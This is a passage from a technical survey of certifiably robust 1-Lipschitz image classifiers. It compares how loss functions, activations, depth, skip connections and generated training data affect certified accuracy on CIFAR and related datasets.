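AOL's certified accuracy at radius 108/255 is 12.4 points above SOC's with the larger offset and temperature, but 2.5 points below it with the smaller ones. With the smaller values, AOL's accuracy is also close to SOC's at the other radii, so its advantage at large radii comes from the loss. The AOL network trained with the smaller values also matches the 33.0 percent published for the largest CPL network at 108/255, whereas AOL Large leads CPL by 16 points there. The architectures and training times still differ, so the remaining differences of one or two points are weak evidence about the layers.

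### Certificate regularization

Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, started from a different complaint about cross-entropy. Once the loss for an image is small, its gradient hardly widens the gap any further, even if the network could achieve a wider one. They therefore subtract a multiple of the certified radius from the loss:

$$\ell = \text{crossentropy} - \gamma\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{g}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

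Every correctly classified image gets an additional weight of $\gamma/\sqrt2$, however wide its gap is. The maximum with zero excludes misclassified images. Without it, the loss penalized those images so heavily that the gaps of correctly classified images stayed small. $\gamma$ is 0.5 in the paper's description of the experiments but 0.1 in its results, so the additional weight is either 0.35 or 0.07.

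The same paper replaces MaxMin with the Householder activation, a version of MaxMin with a learnable parameter. Its main result on CIFAR-10, a gain of 5.81 points at 108/255 for the 15-layer network, includes both changes. The tables list them one after the other, which shows that 1.44 points come from the activation and 4.37 from the regularization. The next table averages these effects over all eight networks, which have 5 to 40 layers and all use SOC.

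| Change | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Householder activation instead of MaxMin | +0.9 | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| Certificate regularization added | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.7 | +4.7 |

The activation raises accuracy by a similar amount at every radius. The regularization lowers clean accuracy somewhat and helps more at larger radii, as one would expect if it mainly widens gaps that are already positive. Singla and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as minor, 0.29 points for the 15-layer network, because they compare the original network with the final one, which has both changes. Regularization alone lowers that network's clean accuracy by 1.02 points, and the better activation recovers most of the loss.

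On CIFAR-100 the regularization adds an average of only 0.4 points at 36/255 and 1.3 at 108/255. Changing the last layer helps more. The original last layer requires the weight vectors of the 100 classes to be perpendicular, so training cannot adjust one class without moving the others. Singla and colleagues only require each vector to have length 1, and divide each score gap by the distance between the two classes' vectors instead of by $\sqrt2$. This adds an average of 3.8 points at 36/255 and 2.6 at 108/255, but makes little difference on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-100 comparison in which only one method uses this last layer can therefore be off by several points.

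### A nonlinear last layer with its own loss

Singla and Feizi changed the loss more when they added a curvature-based certificate (CRC) to SOC in 2022. They replaced the last linear layer with a small network that has one hidden layer and no Lipschitz constraint. All earlier layers are 1-Lipschitz, so a safe radius for the small network's input is also safe for the image. They derived the certificate from a bound on the small network's curvature, meaning how quickly its slope can change.

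With ordinary training, this design gave high clean accuracy but very small certified radii. Singla and Feizi therefore train on the worst perturbation of length up to 36/255 at the input of the small network and add a penalty on its curvature. These changes raise the 15-layer network's clean accuracy from 77.8 to 79.4 percent and its certified accuracy from 62.5 to 67.0 percent at 36/255 and from 31.2 to 38.3 percent at 108/255.

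Accuracy rises at every radius here, unlike in the AOL ablation, where there were trade-offs. The loss is a necessary part of the method, but the gains can't come from it alone, since the small network is more expressive than a linear layer and the new version also has a different pooling layer, which reduces the resolution. In the main tables, the new pooling layer, last layer and loss are added together, so the results don't show how much each contributes.

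### GloRo, EMMA and logit annealing

The remaining losses differ in which rival classes and which images they emphasize. Brau and colleagues explain how these losses work but do not measure their separate effects.

GloRo bounds the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the whole network instead of fixing it at 1. It adds an extra class for "not certified", whose score is the highest rival score plus $L\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. This score exceeds the correct class's score exactly when the gap between the correct class and its highest rival is too small for a certificate at radius $\varepsilon$. Training uses plain cross-entropy over all classes, including the extra one.

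This is closer to the offset loss than it looks. For a correctly classified image with two ordinary classes and gap $g$, the probability of the correct class is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-g} + e^{L\sqrt2\,\varepsilon - g}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m-g}}, \qquad m = \log\left(1 + e^{L\sqrt2\,\varepsilon}\right),$$

which is what an offset of $m$ at temperature 1 would give. Suppose $L = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 36/255$. The offset is then 1.17, and dividing all scores by 4 gives a 1-Lipschitz network with $m = 0.29$ and $t = 0.25$, not far from the settings of Prach and colleagues. Training can change $L$, however, so a GloRo network in effect learns its own temperature. A comparison between GloRo and a 1-Lipschitz layer at a fixed temperature therefore also compares a learned temperature with a chosen one.

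EMMA, the loss of the GloRo network LiResNet, makes the offset depend on the strongest rival of each image. A fixed offset requires the same lead over every rival, including distant ones, while EMMA requires the large radius only against the closest one. The earlier example with 98 distant rivals suggests that this should help most with many classes, where a high temperature otherwise puts most of the weight on rivals that don't affect the certificate.

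Logit annealing puts less weight on widening the gap for images that are already comfortably above the target. Brau and colleagues describe the aim as freeing capacity for the bulk of the images. This is nearly the opposite of certificate regularization, which keeps rewarding wide gaps. Either can be reasonable, depending on the radius. Widening the gap of an image that is already safe at 36/255 can't raise certified accuracy at that radius, but it may certify the image at 108/255. BRO and logit annealing were introduced together, so comparing the complete BRO network with an older one doesn't isolate the effect of the layer.

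### Loss and layer effects side by side

The next table compares the effects of changing the loss and changing the layer on CIFAR-10, in percentage points. The two rows comparing SOC with BCOP and Cayley come from Singla and colleagues, who trained all three layers in the same architecture with MaxMin. Both rows are for the 10-layer network, the depth at which BCOP and Cayley did best.

| Change | 36/255 | 108/255 |
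|---|---|---|
| Loss: AOL, from $m=\sqrt2/4$, $t=1/16$ to $m=\sqrt2$, $t=1/4$ | −0.4 | +14.9 |
| Loss: certificate regularization added to SOC (average) | +0.7 | +4.7 |
| Layer: SOC instead of BCOP | +2.4 | +3.0 |
| Layer: SOC instead of Cayley | +2.9 | +3.2 |
| Layer: best instead of worst after 24 hours with equal time budgets | +5.2 | – |

The choice of layer affects certified accuracy more than the choice between sensible losses at radius 36/255, but less at 108/255. A lead of ten points or more at 108/255 probably comes from a different offset or temperature in the loss. A badly chosen loss lowers accuracy substantially even at 36/255, where the first setting in the AOL ablation scores almost 18 points below the second.

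Using the same loss for every layer removes most of this problem, but the loss can still affect layers differently. For example, a network whose layers shrink distances might have score gaps only 80 percent as large as those of an otherwise identical network. The same offset of 0.40 and temperature of 0.25 would then act like 0.50 and 0.31 in the other network. Prach and colleagues did not adjust these constants for each layer. The AOL ablation suggests that this had little influence on their ranking at 36/255, because multiplying both constants by four changed certified accuracy at that radius by only 0.4 points. At larger radii, a fair comparison would have to tune the loss separately for each layer or compare certified accuracies at equal clean accuracy.

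## Experiments that change activation, depth or skip connections

SOC and CPL ranked highest on CIFAR-10 in the equal-budget experiment, and BCOP and Cayley ranked lowest. Prach and colleagues explain this order by how easily a layer can act as the identity map, which returns its input unchanged. They put CPL, SLL and SOC first because these layers' formulas start with $x$ and add a correction, which lets the layers imitate a skip connection. AOL and LOT come next because they start training close to the identity, and BCOP and Cayley come last.

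### How acting as the identity could help

The proposed mechanism concerns the batch variance, which measures how far apart a layer's outputs for different images are. An orthogonal layer preserves it, but MaxMin usually reduces it. A decomposition from a proof in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (Prach and Lampert, 2023) shows why. For a pair of channels $(a, b)$, MaxMin leaves $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ unchanged and replaces $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ with its absolute value, so two images with values of opposite sign for $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ can end up at the same point. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and normally distributed with equal means and variances, $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ keeps only $1 - 2/\pi \approx 36$ percent of its variance, and the pair as a whole loses about 32 percent.

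A second MaxMin directly after the first changes nothing, because the pairs are already sorted. A network therefore loses no further variance if the layer between two MaxMins is the identity. A layer that mixes the channels produces new, unsorted pairs, which the next MaxMin sorts.

Lost variance limits the gaps between class scores. Two images from different classes can both have wide gaps only if their score vectors are far apart, and the squared distance between score vectors, averaged over all pairs of images in a batch, is twice the batch variance.

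### Why the ranking does not prove the explanation

All seven layers can represent the identity exactly. Cayley does so when its skew-symmetric matrix is zero, and AOL and LOT when their free matrix is the identity. BCOP can too, although each of its two-pixel pieces must move half the channels to a neighbouring pixel. If one vertical piece uses the projection $P$ and the next uses $I-P$, together they move every channel by one pixel, and centring the kernel undoes the shift. The explanation must therefore depend on initialization and on what gradient descent finds in practice, which the ranking doesn't measure.

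With only seven layer types, other properties fit the ranking about as well. CPL and SOC are also the only two layers whose operation counts have no $c^3$ term. CPL and SLL each contain a ReLU and are followed by MaxMin, and in preliminary experiments Prach and colleagues got better results with both activations than with the ReLU alone.

Some results contradict the proposed order. LOT has no skip connection but beats SLL on CIFAR-10. In the *Technical Appendix*'s ranking of individual networks, LOT-S and even LOT-XS, the smallest network, are ahead of every SLL network. SLL also ranks at or near the bottom on the other three datasets, while BCOP comes second on Imagenette.

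The test with 1×1 kernels gives another reason to doubt the identity explanation for SOC. SOC's formula still starts with $x$, so it can imitate a skip connection as easily as before. But its lead over BCOP on CIFAR-10 disappears, which suggests that much of this lead came from the wide area its repeated 3×3 convolutions cover. CPL remains about five points ahead of BCOP with 1×1 kernels, so the identity explanation fits CPL better.

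No experiment in the comparison by Brau and colleagues added or removed a layer's skip connection while keeping everything else the same. Their statement that the comparison "empirically proved" that the residual term improves performance is therefore too strong.

### A more expressive activation

Prach and Lampert changed the activation and kept the layer. They started from a limitation of MaxMin, which they demonstrate with the function

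$$\mathcal N(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & x \le -\tfrac12 \\ -x & -\tfrac12 \le x \le \tfrac12 \\ x-1 & x \ge \tfrac12 . \end{cases}$$

$\mathcal N$ is 1-Lipschitz and has only three straight pieces, but no MaxMin network made of 1-Lipschitz layers can represent it on the whole line. At the first fold that affects the signal, two inputs at equal distances on either side of the fold get the same value in the folded coordinate. If that coordinate carried a share $\theta^2$ of the squared distance between them, the later layers cannot restore it, so the average slope between the two inputs is at most $\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$, however far apart they are. But the average slope of $\mathcal N$ between $-x$ and $x$ is $1 - 1/x$ for $x \ge \tfrac12$, which approaches 1 as $x$ grows.

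The proof relies on inputs that are arbitrarily far apart, so Prach and Lampert also tried to fit $\mathcal N$ on the interval from −3 to 3. They trained networks with three AOL layers of width 40 on 1,000 points for 1,000 epochs. Those with ReLU, MaxMin or absolute value activations visibly failed to match the function.

Their replacement, the N-activation, has the same shape as $\mathcal N$ but learns the positions of its two corners. It becomes the identity if both corners are at zero, and the absolute value if one is at zero and the other is far to the left. Prach and Lampert prove that networks with this activation can represent every one-dimensional 1-Lipschitz function made of finitely many straight pieces.

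For image classification, they used a network similar to the size M one in the equal-budget experiment, with the same offset and temperature. They trained AOL, CPL and SOC networks for 1,000 epochs each. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Layer | 36/255, MaxMin | 36/255, N-activation | 108/255, MaxMin | 108/255, N-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 60.6 | 60.7 | 34.1 | 34.7 |
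| CIFAR-10 | CPL | 62.2 | 63.0 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SOC | 62.3 | 62.2 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | AOL | 30.4 | 30.6 | 14.0 | 14.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | CPL | 31.1 | 31.2 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | SOC | 31.2 | 30.6 | 14.3 | 14.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | AOL | 20.8 | 20.9 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | CPL | 19.0 | 19.3 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SOC | 17.2 | 18.1 | 6.9 | 7.1 |

At 36/255, the N-activation is ahead in seven of nine cases, but its average gain over all nine is only 0.2 points. At 108/255, it is never behind and gains 0.3 points on average. Prach and Lampert conclude that the lack of expressiveness "is not that important in practice".

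Results with the Householder activation support this conclusion. In the SOC networks of Singla and colleagues, it scored an average of 1.3 points higher than MaxMin at 36/255, a larger gain than those from the N-activation here. Yet it is a MaxMin between two rotations, so it adds no new functions if the neighbouring layers can represent the rotations. Its advantage probably comes from easier training.

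The MaxMin columns also compare the three layers after equal numbers of epochs. On Tiny ImageNet, AOL is 3.6 points ahead of SOC, the opposite of what the identity explanation predicts. On CIFAR-10, SOC leads AOL by only 1.7 points. SOC reached 62.3 percent there, while SOC-M in the equal-budget experiment reached 66.0 percent after a similar run of about 1,000 epochs in ten hours, with the same loss, activation and batch size. This difference of 3.7 points between two similar SOC networks is larger than any effect of the activation in the table. The optimizer settings may explain the difference. Prach and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for every network, while Prach and Lampert chose one learning rate per layer type on CIFAR-10, reused it for the other datasets and mention no weight decay.

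### Starting the activation as the identity

An experiment in the same paper is more directly relevant to the identity explanation. By default, Prach and Lampert initialize half of the N-activations as the absolute value and half as the identity, which reproduces MaxMin up to a rotation. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks with every N-activation initialized as the identity, and others with the corners initialized at random positions.

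| Layer | MaxMin-like start | Identity start | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 36/255 | 60.7 | 51.2 | 56.8 |
| CPL, 36/255 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 59.9 |

Activations that start as the identity fold nothing, so they cause no loss of batch variance at the start of training. The AOL network still ends up 9.5 points worse with them. It starts out completely linear and has to learn all its folds. The corners may also move slowly, because Prach and Lampert reduced the corners' learning rate to make training work. CPL is unaffected, probably because its built-in ReLU already makes the network nonlinear.

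Preserving variance is therefore not enough. If the identity explanation is right, the linear layers should stay close to the identity while something else provides the nonlinearity. CPL combines closeness to the identity and nonlinearity in one layer.

### Depth

A layer that can act as the identity should lose little when the network becomes deeper, since extra layers can pass their input through. Meunier and colleagues tested CPL in networks with 100 to 1,000 convolutional layers of 30 channels each. All of them trained without batch normalization, dropout or gradient clipping, although the deepest took a few epochs to start improving. But making the networks very deep did not improve clean accuracy.

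Their main experiments enlarge the network more moderately, but they change depth and width together. The results are averages over three runs on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Convolutional + fully connected layers | Channels | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL-S | 20 + 7 | 45 | 75.6 | 62.3 | 32.2 | 22 |
| CPL-M | 30 + 10 | 60 | 76.8 | 63.3 | 32.5 | 40 |
| CPL-L | 90 + 15 | 60 | 77.7 | 63.9 | 32.9 | 93 |
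| CPL-XL | 120 + 15 | 70 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 33.0 | 163 |

The step from M to L comes closest to a test of depth, because the number of channels stays at 60, although the fully connected layers also become twice as wide. Tripling the number of convolutional layers adds 0.6 points at 36/255 and more than doubles the time per epoch. Reducing the batch size of CPL-S from 256 to 64 also adds 0.6 points, from 62.3 to 62.9 percent, and an epoch then takes 48 seconds.

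In the reproduction by Meunier and colleagues, SOC's certified accuracy also rises slightly with depth, from 62.0 percent with 10 layers to 62.7 percent with 20. Singla and colleagues tested networks of up to 40 layers and found that BCOP and Cayley did best with 10. The identity explanation predicts this difference, which suggests that the 26 convolutions in the equal-budget network put BCOP and Cayley at a disadvantage. Depth can't explain their whole deficit, because SOC was already ahead of both with 10 layers.

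### Skip connections without a fixed Lipschitz constant

The skip connection probably contributes much of CPL's stability. Meunier and colleagues replaced the step length $2/\|W\|_2^2$ with a constant, which keeps the skip connection but removes the Lipschitz guarantee, and training remained stable. With a constant step of 1, clean accuracy rose to 85.1 percent. Under an attack with perturbations of length 36/255, however, accuracy fell to 61.5 percent, less than the 62.3 percent that CPL-S certifies against every attack of that length.

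Adding the Lipschitz constants of the two terms in a block $x + F(x)$ gives a bound of $1 + \mathrm{Lip}(F)$. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) point out in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that this bound is hard to improve in general. It can be very loose: if $F(x) = -x/2$, the block halves all distances, but the bound is 1.5. LiResNet, a GloRo network that Hu, Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by leaving the activation out of the block. The block is then a single linear map, $I + W$, and the power method can estimate its norm directly.

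A year later, in *A recipe for improved certifiable robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues added dense layers, another name for fully connected layers, and orthogonalized them with the Cholesky decomposition. Brau and colleagues give the formula as

$$Q = \theta L^{-\top}, \qquad \theta^\top\theta = LL^\top,$$

where $L$ is lower triangular. Substituting shows that $Q^\top Q = L^{-1}(LL^\top)L^{-\top} = I$. The computation takes one factorization and the solution of a triangular system, with no iteration.

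The Cholesky method and LOT's formula generally give different matrices. For the example matrix with rows $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$, the Cholesky method gives the identity, while LOT's formula gives a rotation by about 27 degrees. The Cholesky method keeps the direction of the first column and adjusts the later ones, whereas LOT's formula treats all columns alike. Both results are exactly orthogonal, so any difference in accuracy would have to come from how gradient descent updates the parameters.

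The 8-point difference between the two LiResNet scores in the *Technical Appendix* may not come from the dense layers alone, because the later network also used images from a different diffusion model. According to Brau and colleagues, generated images alone can add up to 8 points.

### The last layer

In the normalized last layer of Singla and colleagues, the classes' weight vectors have length 1 but need not be perpendicular, so two similar classes can have vectors only 60 degrees apart. The distance between these vectors is 1, compared with $\sqrt2$ for perpendicular ones, so a score gap of 0.2 certifies a radius of 0.2 instead of 0.14.

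Meunier and colleagues found that this change improved all methods considerably on CIFAR-100, and they used it for every network they compared on that dataset. Certified accuracy at 36/255 was 34.4 percent for the 20-layer SOC network, 33.4 for CPL-XL and 29.2 for Cayley, although CPL-XL had beaten the same kind of SOC network on CIFAR-10.

The comparison also includes the published scores of SOC+, which adds the Householder activation and certificate regularization. For the 20-layer network with a normalized last layer, these two changes together add only 0.4 points at 36/255 and 1.6 at 108/255.

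### What residual ReLU networks can approximate

Murari and colleagues prove that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a compact set as closely as desired, if width and depth may grow. Their residual layers have the form

$$\Phi(x) = x - \tau\, W^\top \sigma(Wx+b), \qquad \|W\|_2 \le 1, \quad 0 \le \tau \le 2 .$$

After rescaling the parameters, every CPL or SLL layer with ReLU fits this form.

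One of the two proofs shows that the networks can form the maximum and minimum of any two functions they represent. With $W = (-1, 1)/\sqrt2$, $b = 0$ and $\tau = 2$, the layer turns $(f, g)$ into $(\max(f,g), \min(f,g))$, so MaxMin is a special case of CPL with fixed weights. The networks can also match any two prescribed values at two points, provided the values are no further apart than the points. A version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem then gives the approximation result.

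The theorem requires the network as a whole to be 1-Lipschitz, but not every layer. The function $\mathcal N$ shows why this matters. It equals

$$\max\big(\min(x+1,\,-x),\; x-1\big),$$

so a network can start by computing $x+1$, $-x$ and $x-1$ side by side. That first map multiplies distances by $\sqrt3$. The finished function is still 1-Lipschitz, but a certificate based on the product of the layers' constants would divide the radius by $\sqrt3$. Murari and colleagues acknowledge that the unconstrained first map causes problems in practice. In a second theorem, they insert norm-constrained linear maps between the residual layers and obtain the same result with a fixed width.

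The scalar case does not directly cover classifiers, which output one score per class. Brau and colleagues describe the case of several outputs as unknown, but Murari and colleagues state that their result extends to it.

Meunier and colleagues were more pessimistic about CPL. They state that some 1-Lipschitz linear maps cannot be approximated by any number of linear CPL steps, which are symmetric matrices with spectral norm at most 1. This appears to be wrong for ordinary square matrices, because every 1-Lipschitz one is the product of an orthogonal matrix and a symmetric matrix with norm at most 1, and every orthogonal matrix is a product of reflections, which are symmetric.

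Approximation theorems are a poor guide to the accuracy of trained networks, because they don't limit how large the network has to be or show that gradient descent will find the right weights or that the result will classify new images well. The theorem of Murari and colleagues explains why ReLU, which limits networks without skip connections, is no obstacle inside CPL and SLL. But it applies equally to both layers, so it doesn't explain why CPL scored 2.4 points higher than SLL on CIFAR-10 after 24 hours of training.

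## Experiments that change the training data

Prach and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks only on the real training images, 50,000 in each dataset. Several other papers add a million or more artificial images from a diffusion model. The extra images can raise certified accuracy by more than the 5.2 points that separated the best layer from the worst on CIFAR-10 after 24 hours of training.

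### How generated images enter training

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. After training it on labelled images, researchers can generate any number of new images for a chosen class and label them with that class. Some of these labels are wrong, because a generated image can look more like another class.

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, trained networks on a mix of real images and images generated by an elucidating diffusion model (EDM). The EDM was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so the experiment used no outside images. They built pools of 50,000 to 10 million generated images and drew 70 percent of each epoch's images from the pool and the rest from the real training set. Each epoch still contained 50,000 images, so networks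 with and without generated data trained for the same number of steps.

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, also trained their EDM only on the dataset in question, but they then scored each generated image with an ordinary classifier and discarded the lowest-scoring 20%. That classifier had been trained on 940 million outside images before they fitted its last layer to CIFAR, so their training data depended indirectly on those images.

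### Gains for LOT and GloRo

Altstidl and colleagues tested two methods that certify robustness to Euclidean perturbations, LOT and the GloRo network LiResNet. The table shows the largest version of each, with certified accuracy at radius 36/255. All figures are percentages except the gain, which is in percentage points.

| Dataset | Network | Clean, real only | Clean, with generated | Certified, real only | Certified, with generated | Gain in certified |
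|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LOT | 76.6 | 81.4 | 64.4 | 69.1 | +4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 79.3 | 80.3 | 65.2 | 68.1 | +2.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | LOT | 46.6 | 50.7 | 32.9 | 36.6 | +3.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | GloRo | 51.6 | 51.7 | 36.4 | 38.9 | +2.5 |

The best published LOT score on CIFAR-10 is 69.1 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for an earlier LOT network with 27 million parameters. The *Technical Appendix* lists the newer network with only 5 million parameters. This is probably a mix-up with the pool of 5 million generated images used in its training, since the newer network has 40 layers and the earlier one had 25. The higher score is therefore not evidence that a much smaller network can do better. The generated images clearly helped, however, since the same 40-layer network scored 64.4 percent after equally long training on real images alone.

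Enlarging the pool stopped helping at about one million images. The LOT network reached 68.9 percent with one million, 69.1 with 5 million and 69.0 with 10 million. An earlier version of the study, *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), tested only these three amounts, and the later version added smaller pools that show where the gains level off.

Longer training helped LOT only with generated images. Going from 200 to 600 epochs raised the 40-layer network's certified accuracy from 67.5 to 69.1 percent with 5 million generated images, but left it almost unchanged with real images, at 64.5 and 64.4 percent.

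Altstidl and colleagues attribute LOT's improvement to better clean accuracy, since the distribution of certified radii hardly changed. In their counts of individual test images, 573 went from correct but uncertified to certified, and 478 went from misclassified to correct but uncertified. The generated data thus widened score gaps across the test set, while the number of correct but uncertified images stayed almost the same.

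They also tested networks that certify a different kind of perturbation, in which every colour value may change by up to 8/255. Generated images raised SortNet's certified accuracy by at most 1.7 points with dropout and 5.3 points without it. Dropout reduces overfitting by randomly switching off units during training. Across all four methods, the gain was larger where generated images reduced the difference between training and test accuracy more.

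Generated data does not help every certified method. MTL-IBP, which tracks bounds on activations through the network instead of limiting Lipschitz constants, had about 35 percent certified accuracy with real images and zero with 5 million generated ones.

### The ablation by Hu and colleagues

Hu and colleagues varied the generator, the filter and the mix of images in the training data for their Cholesky-based LiResNet. In the table, IDDPM is an older diffusion model. The last two columns give certified accuracy at 36/255, in percent.

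| Generator | Filtered | Real : generated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1:0 | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| IDDPM | no | 1:1 | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| IDDPM | yes | 1:1 | 75.9 | 47.6 |
| EDM | no | 1:1 | 76.1 | 47.3 |
| EDM | yes | 1:1 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| EDM | yes | 1:2 | 77.1 | 49.2 |
| EDM | yes | 1:3 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| EDM | yes | 0:1 | 75.4 | 47.6 |

The best mix adds 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 on CIFAR-100, more than the 8 points that Brau and colleagues mention. Most of the gain comes from using generated images at all, since the older generator without a filter already adds 6.4 and 7.5 points. The filter adds only 0.3 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 to 1.2 on CIFAR-100, so the outside images it relies on matter little. The filter probably helps more on CIFAR-100 because a generator produces more mislabelled images when there are many similar classes.

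The Cholesky-based LiResNet has the highest CIFAR-10 score among the published results, 11.1 points above the best network trained without generated images. Trained on real images alone, it would lead by only 2.2 points. Of its 8-point lead over the older LiResNet, Hu and colleagues attribute 2.5 points to their better data pipeline and the rest to changes in the architecture and the dense layers.

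Training only on generated images is better than training only on real ones, by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.6 on CIFAR-100. Altstidl and colleagues also saw an improvement with a small LOT network. This is surprising because the generator learned from the real images. The likely reason is that a classifier has less opportunity to memorize individual images when it trains on a million plausible variations of them, even if these include no new photographs.

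### How certified accuracy grows with real data

Generated images differ from real ones in quality as well as number. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, avoided this problem by training on subsets of the real data. When they divided the number of images by some factor, they multiplied the epochs by the same factor, so every network received the same amount of computation. They used AOL and CPL layers, in an eight-layer fully connected network and a convolutional network similar to the one in the equal-budget experiment.

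On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set, up to the full 50,000 images, added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at 36/255. On CIFAR-100, the curve was almost flat for the smallest subsets. On MNIST, where accuracy is already high, it flattened for the largest ones. Prach and Lampert therefore describe the overall relationship as S-shaped, with a middle part where accuracy grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of images.

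They offer a tentative explanation for the logarithm. Suppose the prediction for a test image depends only on its few nearest training images. The $n$-th training image is then among them with a probability proportional to $1/n$. Going from $n$ to $2n$ images therefore brings an expected number of improvements proportional to

$$\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}\frac1i \approx \ln 2,$$

which is the same for every doubling. If each improvement is worth about the same, accuracy grows by a constant amount per doubling.

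More computation without more data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. Prach and Lampert conclude that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance. Doubling the data helped about as much as switching from the worst layer to the best in the equal-budget experiment, which supports their conclusion.

They also trained on up to a million generated images, for 3,000 epochs per run. Certified accuracy kept rising beyond 50,000 images, but the gains eventually diminished for networks of fixed size, which may be partly due to lower image quality. If the rule of 5 points per doubling continued to hold beyond 50,000 images, going from 50,000 to 1.05 million would add 22 points, far more than the 4.7 points gained by LOT or the 8.9 by the LiResNet. Under the same rule, LOT's gain would take about 45,000 additional real images and the LiResNet's about 120,000. Nobody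 has tested the rule with that many real CIFAR images.

### Why robustness might need more data

Prach and Lampert also prove that robust classification can require vastly more data than ordinary classification. They construct a problem with $d$ input values. The first $d-1$ are randomly $+1$ or $-1$, and an arbitrary function $\varphi$ assigns a label of $+1$ or $-1$ to each combination. The last input value is the label multiplied by a tiny number $\delta$:

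$$x_d = \delta\,\varphi(x_1,\dots,x_{d-1}).$$

An ordinary classifier can always get the label right by reading the sign of $x_d$. But a perturbation of length $\delta$ can set $x_d$ to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn $\varphi$, and it can only guess for combinations missing from the training data. A perfect robust classifier exists, because applying $\varphi$ to the large values gives the label, but the training data is not enough to find it.

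For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 input values. The 22 large ones have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2 percent of them. No learning method can therefore exceed 50.6 percent robust accuracy on average over all functions $\varphi$. Each additional input value doubles the number of examples required.

The theorem shows that such problems exist but doesn't show that CIFAR-10 is one of them. To look for similarities between CIFAR-10 and these problems, Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They kept only some of the 3,072 components and trained an ordinary network and a CPL network on the result. All figures are percentages.

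| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | CPL, certified on training images | CPL, certified on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |

The components from 513 onwards contain only 2 percent of the variance, yet an ordinary network classifies 85 percent of the test images correctly from them. The CPL network cannot use these components because, like $x_d$ in the theorem, they differ so little between images that a perturbation can erase the differences. The resemblance is limited, because the first 512 components alone give the CPL network almost its full certified accuracy. CIFAR-10 therefore has large features that generalize, and the experiment does not show that the dataset needs exponentially many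 images.

### Underfitting or too little data

A network underfits if it cannot fit even its training images, and overfits if it fits them much better than new ones. Hu and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz networks mainly underfit, citing the original LiResNet, which could not overfit CIFAR-10 even with additional blocks and channels. More data usually helps by reducing overfitting, but they believe that generated images help because they are easier on average, so the network wastes less capacity on memorizing outliers and images near the decision boundary. They support this by noting that training accuracy rises faster on generated images.

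Prach and Lampert tested the underfitting claim by trying to overfit. They trained a convolutional CPL network and a fully connected AOL network for 3,000 epochs with an offset of $\sqrt2$ and no augmentation. Both networks fitted the training images robustly, and the AOL network's certified accuracy on those images was almost perfect even at radius 1. Both did much worse on test images at every radius. Even with augmentation, the CPL network in the table above certifies 93 percent of the training images but only 62 percent of the test images, and a lack of capacity does not explain this gap.

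The experiments with different pool sizes also suggest that easier images aren't the whole explanation. Altstidl and colleagues drew their pools without selecting for easy images and kept the share of generated images at 70 percent. The average difficulty should therefore have been the same for every pool, but larger pools still helped until they reached about a million images. Easier images may also contribute, but the ablation by Hu and colleagues doesn't show whether they do, because going from real to generated images changes both difficulty and variety. Hu and colleagues also report that their network overfits when it trains only on generated images, which is hard to reconcile with the network generally lacking capacity.

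The two views are easier to reconcile if the limiting factor depends on the amount of data. With 50,000 images and long training, a 1-Lipschitz network can fit the training set and mainly needs more varied images. With a million more images, further data helps much less, and network size and training length should matter more. Prach and Lampert limit their own conclusion in this way, since they expect larger networks to help once the training set is orders of magnitude larger. The LOT results show a small effect in the same direction. After 600 epochs, going from 10 to 40 layers added 0.6 points with real images and 1.0 with generated ones.

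A short training run can also make a network appear to underfit. Robust overfitting took thousands of epochs to develop, while many large networks in the equal-budget experiment trained for only a few hundred.

### Ordinary augmentation

Prach and colleagues augmented the CIFAR training images with random crops and horizontal flips. For Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette they used RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen changes such as rotations or colour shifts. Differences in layer rankings between CIFAR and the other two datasets therefore reflect the augmentation as well as the images.

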